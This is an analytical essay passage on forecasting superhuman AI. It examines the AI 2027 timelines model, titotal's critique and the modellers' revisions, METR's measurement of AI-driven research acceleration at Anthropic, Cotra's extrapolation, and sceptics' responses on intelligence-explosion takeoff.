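They give two other arguments for the curve. First, an AI system better than people at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must have become superexponential by then. METR makes the same point in its paper. Second, they argue that long tasks share more skills than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas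 going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes better planning and correction of mistakes, which improve performance on all long tasks.

The argument from infinity shows that the curve has to bend at some point if AI eventually surpasses people at everything, but not that the bend begins at tasks of a few hours, as a forecast for 2027 requires. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that growth could stay close to exponential until quite late, but they think a gradual change is more likely than an abrupt one.

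In response to the argument from shared skills, titotal calculated what the curve implies at long horizons. With the model's central inputs, AI goes from doing tasks that would take a person 1,000 working years to tasks that would take 10,000 in about five weeks. Companies cannot add much computing power or data in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately. It is hard to name anything else that would improve so fast.

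Lifland estimated how hard various jumps would be, then calculated what his answers implied for α. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks gave about 7%, while comparing the latter with the jump from one year to four years gave about 30%. By his own estimates, his fixed 10% was too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones. He found no equally simple curve that fitted better, and kept the form. He chose 8% as the new central value, partly because 30% disagreed badly with past data.

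Redwood Research's more recent *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some support from practice. It argues that growth is already well into the superexponential stage for software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI system can keep noticing its mistakes and trying again. It also describes AI as limited by poor judgement on many other kinds of work. Choosing which experiments to run is hard to check, so a company that wants to automate its research can't assume the same growth there.

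### Speed-ups and the backcast

The time-horizon model also includes AI R&D acceleration, meaning that AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's central estimates were that AI made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that superhuman coders would make it 8.5 times as fast. The simulation raises this multiplier gradually, whichever growth curve it is using. Titotal objected that the "exponential" curve was therefore superexponential as well. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the label could confuse people and added a qualification to the write-up.

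A more serious problem emerged when titotal ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate in the same write-up was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. For some earlier dates, the model's speed-up multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI had slowed researchers down.

The cause was a mistake in the code. The program raised the multiplier by equal ratios, so halfway to a superhuman coder it was 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The geometric mean of those two numbers is 0.87, so the halfway multiplier should have been 1.87. Extended into the past, the intended version approaches 1 but never falls below it. Correcting the mistake moved Lifland's median forecast for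 a superhuman coder about nine months later.

With the correction, the superexponential curve matches METR's past data much better and the exponential curve matches the oldest points worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they were lucky, because they had not run a backcast before publishing. The match is therefore a slightly better test than if they had adjusted the model to produce it. But the data points are few and noisy, and Lifland and Kokotajlo give little weight to the earliest.

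Their check on research speed is weaker. Nobody had measured how much AI sped up research in each past year, so they compared the corrected model with the average guess of six people: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the AI Futures Project. The model now matches its makers' beliefs about the past reasonably well, which is useful but doesn't show that those beliefs are right.

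### The RE-Bench fit that the simulation never used

In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, about what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours per problem. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to past scores, which gave a date in 2026.

Such a fit depends heavily on where the curve levels off, and early data give almost no information about that. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, it came out close to the existing scores, so that AI would never reach 1.5. Titotal did not believe that result and offered it to show that the data could not determine the ceiling. Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that METR's estimates of the achievable scores, together with the scores people had already reached, justified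 a higher ceiling. They are right about this, since a ceiling near 0.6 made no sense when a tenth of the human attempts had scored above 1.2.

Titotal then found that the simulation code did not contain the fitted curve. It drew its dates from ranges each forecaster had typed in. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after learning that one of its tables listed those ranges. He still thought readers would assume the curve had produced the dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo defend using judgement to adjust a fit, but they have reworded the passage. They also basically agree that the RE-Bench stage had no purpose, and they blame the rush to publish.

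The estimates for the remaining stages were guesses from the start. These stages covered obstacles such as working in huge codebases, coping without immediate feedback and becoming cheap enough to run in large numbers. Lifland's central estimates for the time needed to overcome them add up to 24.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress, while those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up to 62 months. Neither side could check its figures, because no system had yet overcome any of these obstacles.

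### Six curves through the same points

A modeller who can choose the shape of a curve can get very different forecasts from the same data. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's results, each with three parameters. One was the superexponential curve, and in the other, growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite. They fit the past about equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential curve gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives one of a few months.

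He then drew six curves, each with a plausible-sounding excuse for ignoring whichever points it missed, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder:

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve with speed-ups, at Jurkovic's central inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
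| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues as an exponential | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently and never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Titotal endorsed none of these curves, and the two fastest have since proved wrong. They predicted that AI would complete tasks of about 250 hours with an 80% success rate by the middle of 2026. In May 2026, the upper limit of METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 55 hours, even at a 50% success rate. One of the two failed curves came from the April 2025 model, though the coding mistake had made it faster than Lifland intended.

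Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had themselves given weight to several curves, liked the exercise and said it would have suited their own blog. But they dispute titotal's advice to keep models simple. METR's chart had 11 points at the time, and by titotal's count the full time-horizon model had nine adjustable inputs, far more than 11 points can determine. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that they would otherwise adjust for the same factors in their heads, where nobody could inspect the adjustment. Writing a guess down does let other people see and change it, but it also puts the guess in the same table as METR's measurements, where a hurried reader may mistake it for one.

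### The published graph

This confusion was worst in a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed METR's data with a steep curve reaching a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander shared a version of it as "AI 2027's prediction", and in April 2025 he and Kokotajlo each pointed to new models that fell near the curve.

The curve did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and titotal noted that including them would have made the fit look worse. It also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, when METR's figure was 15. When Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it was unrepresentative. Months later, he and Kokotajlo found that the program had also mistakenly applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon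 instead of the horizon itself.

They apologised, but argue that the graph had understated their case. During 2025 the curve was higher than the timelines model's typical path, so if new AI systems were landing on the curve, they were ahead of that path, which is a reason to expect superhuman coders sooner. That is a fair point about the date, but it doesn't support the model, because data well above a model's path count against it even when they make its conclusion more alarming. The new points were also mainly evidence of how fast horizons were doubling, as Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge, and gave little evidence of whether the doublings were getting shorter.

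### Whether to use a flawed model

Titotal had seen people base life decisions on the model and concluded that they should not, because it had neither a strong theory nor a good match to existing data. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding errors. In their first reply, in June 2025, they called theirs the "least bad" timelines model available and challenged critics to produce a better one. Titotal had already declined in the critique to offer an alternative model, saying it would probably be shaky too, and had recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

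Lifland answers that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who spends three years at law school is betting that AI will not soon upend the profession, whether or not they put a number on it. Someone who is extremely uncertain could spread the odds evenly over the next thousand years or take seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies, and these lead to different plans. He and Kokotajlo think modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

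Mowshowitz defended the model, with reservations. He thought titotal was judging it by the standards of physics, which no existing AI forecast meets, and that people still have to make decisions without such a forecast. He agreed that nearly every input needed more uncertainty, and said he would take the detailed list of obstacles out of the final calculation. He also accepted that even the least bad model has to reach some minimum quality to be useful, but he thought this one did.

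Another defence was that wrongly ignoring the model could do more harm than wrongly acting on it. Someone who saves less for a few years, or leaves university to work on AI safety, can recover if superhuman AI fails to appear, but a government that did nothing because the model was flawed might not recover if its forecast were right. The same argument could be made for any model that predicts something terrible, however badly made. It is a reason to prepare for early dates, which titotal never opposed, but not a reason to think those dates likely.

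A poor model is not always better than none. One commenter recalled an economics paper that politicians used in the 2010s to justify austerity across Europe, until other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. The paper's numbers had given the case for austerity more authority than opinion alone would have.

One of the scenario's authors has said that the team had formed its views and mostly finished *AI 2027* before METR published its chart. A defender of the project described the modelling as a check that those views did not contradict known trends. That is a respectable use for a model, but it means the 2027 forecast deserves the weight of several experienced forecasters' opinion, and no extra weight because a simulation gave a similar result. Since December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up has carried a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". If the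 disclaimer had been there in April 2025, much of titotal's complaint about presentation would not have applied.

### What the repairs changed

The modellers have revised their work repeatedly, and the table shows which of titotal's objections each revision meets, along with Lifland's median. The 2025 medians up to and including the bug fix are for a superhuman coder and come from the time-horizon model. Later medians are for an automated coder, a similar milestone at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

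| Revision | Objection it meets | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Original, April 2025 | – | August 2027 |
| May 2025 | No uncertainty on α | February 2029 |
| Bug fix, added to the May changes | Backcast contradicts the authors' own estimates | November 2029 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Unused RE-Bench fit; no check against the past | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | None | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Reliance on one trend and on the shape of its curve (in part) | January 2030 |

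The biggest change in May 2025, which had little to do with α, was to allow for diminishing returns, meaning that researchers need ever more effort for the same amount of progress. Lifland made this change after prompting from another critic, Peter Johnson, and it alone moved the time-horizon median 13 months later. Lifland also let superexponential growth begin at longer horizons instead of at the start of the simulation. Titotal found this odder than the earlier version, because the recent speed-up in METR's data could no longer support an assumption that growth becomes superexponential only later. Lifland replied that the argument for superexponential growth is strongest at long horizons.

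Together with the bug fix and some smaller changes, these revisions cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo call that change substantial but normal for a young field. The new estimate still supports the original's main claim, that 2027 was a serious possibility, but not the claim that it was more likely than not.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both earlier models that December and moved the median for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it modelled AI R&D acceleration better. A fuller version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), explains that the team now expected less help from AI before coding is fully automated, and warns readers not to trust this or any other model completely. The simulation starts in 2012, so readers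 can compare its path with what happened, and they can change the inputs on a website. The new model drops the RE-Bench stage but keeps superexponential growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they should have given such growth more than 45%, so titotal's objection to the curve is the one they have rejected outright.

In April 2026 the forecasts shifted towards earlier dates again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because measurements of new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that reduction brings the date forward by about six months even on a plain exponential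 curve. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so his impression of one model could account for a good part of the change.

### Adding coding uplift and revenue

By August the team was criticizing its own method in terms similar to titotal's. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that extrapolating time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree so strongly about the superexponential curve that their predictions differ vastly. The team added two other ways of estimating a date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

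They prefer uplift and offer a simple version with three inputs. It assumes that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. That part must therefore grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

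| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 |

The choice of threshold, which caused problems for time horizons, hardly matters here. Using the full AI Futures Model's threshold of 32 instead of 20 changes the result by less than four months. Most of the uncertainty is now about how much AI helps engineers today. This is an improvement because researchers can measure that by experiment, whereas nobody can yet test what an automated coder will require.

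Estimates of the uplift are still imprecise. A METR experiment put it between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, asked in April 2026, gave answers averaging 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement between the two, and the table shows that relying on either source alone would move his date by most of a year or more.

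The doubling time rests on similar evidence. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after allowing for an unusually strong model. Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that a steady exaggeration would not create a trend. METR's supporters defend its human timings in the same way. However, enthusiasm inside a company may well rise as its models improve, which would make the true doubling time longer. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because he deferred to other researchers' impressions.

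The three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates, which surprised the team and slightly raised its confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had reached it independently, because the methods share a model and the same three people estimate the inputs that the data don't determine.

Their forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a law that slowed them down would not prove the dates wrong. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is November 2027, Brendan Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030. Lifland's 80% range runs from June 2027 to October 2070. All three use the same model and published data, and the 26-month gap between the earliest and latest medians comes from differences in judgement.

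## From automated research to superintelligence

A superhuman AI researcher would still fall short of superintelligence. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff argue that feedback would lead from one to the other, as AI that can do research improves AI, the improved AI does research faster, and the cycle repeats. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

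Using AI to do AI research won't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work, and they need computing power to test their ideas. Progress speeds up only if AI's research ability grows fast enough to overcome both obstacles.

### When feedback speeds up and when it dies away

Forecasters often measure AI progress in effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, defines the gap between two models as how many times more computing power the older model's developers would have needed, with the algorithms they had, to match the newer one. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, the gap is a factor of four.

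Suppose that AI does all the research at a company that adds no more chips, and that the first doubling of effective compute takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the research AI completes in a month by G, and multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by D. The nth doubling then takes

6 × (D/G)^(n − 1) months

and everything depends on whether G is larger than D:

| G | D | First four doublings, in months | Result |
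|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | Speeds up, infinite after 24 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.41 | 1.5 | 6, 6.4, 6.8, 7.2 | Slows down |

New ideas get harder to find at the same rate in the top and bottom rows, which differ only in how much computing power matters. In the top row, AI that is twice as good does twice as much research, and progress explodes. In the bottom row, research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so doubling the labour alone multiplies research by only the square root of 2, and progress slows down.

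The infinite result has the same cause as the one in the *AI 2027* timelines model. Nobody expects it to happen literally, because some limit would stop the process first. The condition shows whether progress accelerates, but not how far AI would get before reaching that limit.

### Harder ideas and scarce computing power

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the argument. He says that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow stage can hold up a whole research process, and that physical limits end every period of exponential growth. He adds that a claim this strong needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

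The claim that ideas get harder to find is well supported, but the growth condition already allows for it, so what matters is how quickly they get harder. The best-known figures, for computer chips, come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It found that the research effort needed to keep chip density doubling every two years rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That period covers about 21 doublings, so each one needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. If D were 1.14, progress would speed up even in the bottom row of the table. However, chips are not AI software, and chip researchers also got better equipment over those decades, so the figure may understate how hard progress becomes when only labour increases.

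Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale, since a steady rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index and exponential growth in effective compute can describe the same progress. But Thorstad's objection still has force against anyone who shows that effective compute would explode and then assumes that AI's power over the world would too.

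The researcher Ege Erdil puts more weight on bottlenecks. AI researchers learn by running experiments, which require chips, and extra thinking can replace only some of those experiments. Companies have added researchers and chips together, so the historical record doesn't show what extra labour would achieve without extra chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

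Tom Davidson, who models takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, replies that there is more than one bottleneck view. On the strongest view, faster growth in labour makes hardly any difference unless growth in computing power speeds up too. On the moderate views he finds more plausible, computing power only caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Evidence from inside an AI company could test the strongest view, and METR collected some in autumn 2026.

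### What METR measured at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

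The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of analysing the data. When METR analysed the data in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

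The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores don't fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarises this as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR made. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers,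 METR is unsure how well the scores reflect wider ability, and Anthropic's best models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The feedback argument depends on AI being the cause of the faster progress. METR did not measure AI's contribution, but guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

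Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other AI developers. Some of the redactions cover material that a sceptic would want to see. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes one Anthropic researcher whose "favored interpretation" of the data is a non-AI factor that Anthropic blacked out. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the study mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor.

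METR's judgement is still better evidence than Anthropic's word. METR could disclose when a redaction mattered to its findings, and it did. But as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models was restricted. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

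A second document shows why outside access matters. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level its safety policy treats as dramatic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

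Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the feedback loop apart to see which stages the study bears on:

| Stage of the loop | Davidson's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour adds to total research effort, despite limited computing power | Slightly stronger; later bottlenecks still plausible |
| More research effort produces better AI | A bit stronger |

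The second row tests the bottleneck views. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while growth in training compute did not speed up, and if METR is right, the doubling was mostly because of AI. This is evidence against the strongest bottleneck view but not against the moderate ones, which allow for a doubling. Davidson had written six days earlier that the evidence "rules out" the strong view, and then softened the claim. He also points out that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case a company with a fixed stock of chips could not discover or use them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

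Davidson argues that sceptics should update even if they deny that AI caused the speed-up. If AI labour didn't cause it, ordinary research must be producing more progress than people thought, which strengthens the third stage instead. He allows an exception if hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster. This exception matters because two of the quoted researchers mentioned hiring, and METR's confident statement about computing power concerns training, not experiments. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

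### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

Five days after METR's study, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The team calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate, and adding 80% of that increase to 1 roughly reproduces the team's result, giving 1.72.

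Any error in METR's two inputs carries over to this number. If the true acceleration were 1.4, the AI-driven part would be 1.32. If it were 1.9 but only half of it came from AI, the result would be 1.45.

In August, even with the team's most aggressive inputs, Daniel Kokotajlo's, the estimated chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher was then around the end of 2028. Now every member of the team thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

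They tried several ways of reaching a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
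| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first four dates agree fairly well, but, as in August, their agreement is weak support because they all rest largely on what is happening at one company. The straight-line method is the most cautious use of the new rate because it assumes no further acceleration, but it still assumes that the rate is right.

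The February 2027 date is the weakest. When something happens that had less than a 4% chance under a model, either an unlikely event occurred or the model is wrong. Keeping only the runs that match reality assumes the event was unlikely, because it selects the model's most extreme settings without changing its structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had failed and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

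The miss counts against the charge that these forecasters always exaggerate, since their August model predicted too slow a pace. But it isn't a success for the model, because the team had published a detailed forecast of this quantity less than three months earlier, and the first outside measurement fell far into its tail.

### Cotra's route from twofold to tenfold

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, drew a more dramatic conclusion. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more.

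Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each has supplied half the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If algorithms have supplied two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

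Better algorithms in turn come from labour and from experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, with equal weights:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling algorithmic progress requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Months of faster progress use up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Her final figure is about 10, which she calls very uncertain. It would be like giving every researcher at Anthropic ten working days for each calendar day. This would help far more than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way.

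The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, and changing it has two opposite effects:

| Exponent on labour | Labour speed-up needed for 2 to 3 times the algorithmic progress | Effect on algorithmic progress of ten times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 to 4.8 | × 5.0 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 to 9 | × 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 10 to 39 | × 2.0 |

The less labour matters, the larger the labour speed-up calculated from METR's result, and the less any future speed-up will achieve. On these assumptions, a very high estimate of today's labour speed-up can be a sign that computing power is the real constraint, so it is not necessarily more alarming than a low one.

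The last step is to let the acceleration compound. Faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up again, and in Cotra's words "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The word "naive" is important because the extrapolation combines a measured index with METR's guess about the cause and an assumed production function, then extends the result to abilities that no AI system has shown. It also requires the growth condition to hold throughout, which one year of faster progress can't establish.

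### What employees say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. Cotra finds this encouraging for her estimate of 10 times, but it supports the estimate only to the extent that such reports are reliable.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey gave little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including the survey itself.

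Anthropic used that survey to argue that its AI was not yet dangerous, but people on the other side of the argument now use staff reports too. Cotra uses them to cross-check her estimate, and the AI Futures Project extends them in one of its several methods, while warning that the reports may be too optimistic. In one survey about Opus 4.6, 16 employees estimated their productivity gain at between 30% and 700%. The median was 100%, but a few very high answers raised the mean to 152%.

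People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about today's. METR thought its follow-up trial underestimated the speedup from AI because of who declined to take part. It also could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Experiments may therefore now underestimate the speedup, while surveys may overestimate it.

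Even an honest and accurate answer can be ambiguous. An employee who reports a fourfold gain might mean that today's tasks would take four times as long without AI. This overstates the gain, because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. The measure that matters for takeoff is how much faster employees would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, to get the same benefit without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 1.55 on this stricter measure, when Anthropic's survey average was 4.

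Forecasters also disagree about how such a figure translates into overall progress. Redwood Research's post estimated that doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5, or about 8 under the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic estimated that it would take ten times the speed-up its staff were then reporting, or about 40. If the later reports of 12 and METR's overall estimate of 2 are both right, Anthropic's estimate was much too high. But the 12 may be inflated, or AI may have caused less of the doubling than METR thinks. The closeness of Cotra's 10 to the staff's 12 doesn't show which explanation is right, because neither number is a measurement.

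### What sceptics said in November

The strongest public objection concerns timing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI coding agents, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not be explained by the same improvement in training, made a year later.

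METR partly agrees, since it thinks non-AI factors probably mattered in late 2025, but it claims that AI explains most of the pace now. However, OpenAI's faster trend stayed roughly straight after its break, so a change in training methods can evidently keep progress fast for a long time without help from AI agents. METR's reasons for preferring its own explanation are redacted. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation is a serious alternative.

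dprkay refitted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the points well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this mixture. On dprkay's reading, Anthropic has reached about double the old rate only recently, and the figure for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5. That would be a smaller effect so far but a more recent acceleration, so it offers limited comfort to anyone worried about takeoff.

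Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that a report from OpenAI should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding tools and tokens, the units of text that models process, by about 900% after July, yet the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If AI were doubling progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should see a similar gain, since its models are nearly as good. The levelling off doesn't prove that AI isn't helping, because researchers may be choosing better or larger experiments. But it is what we would expect if Erdil is right that AI multiplies the amount of code while the supply of chips limits how many ideas anyone can test.

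Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts METR's finding but worries that people are treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

Later index scores can help separate the explanations. A one-off improvement in training would leave Anthropic's scores rising in a straight line, more steeply than before, while strong feedback should make the line bend upwards. Seth Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that in early December Anthropic disclosed an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. A commenter replied that this was on trend. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, the gap represents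 a little under three months of progress. The faster pace has therefore continued, but a single score can't show whether the line is about to bend.

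## What a scenario can and cannot show

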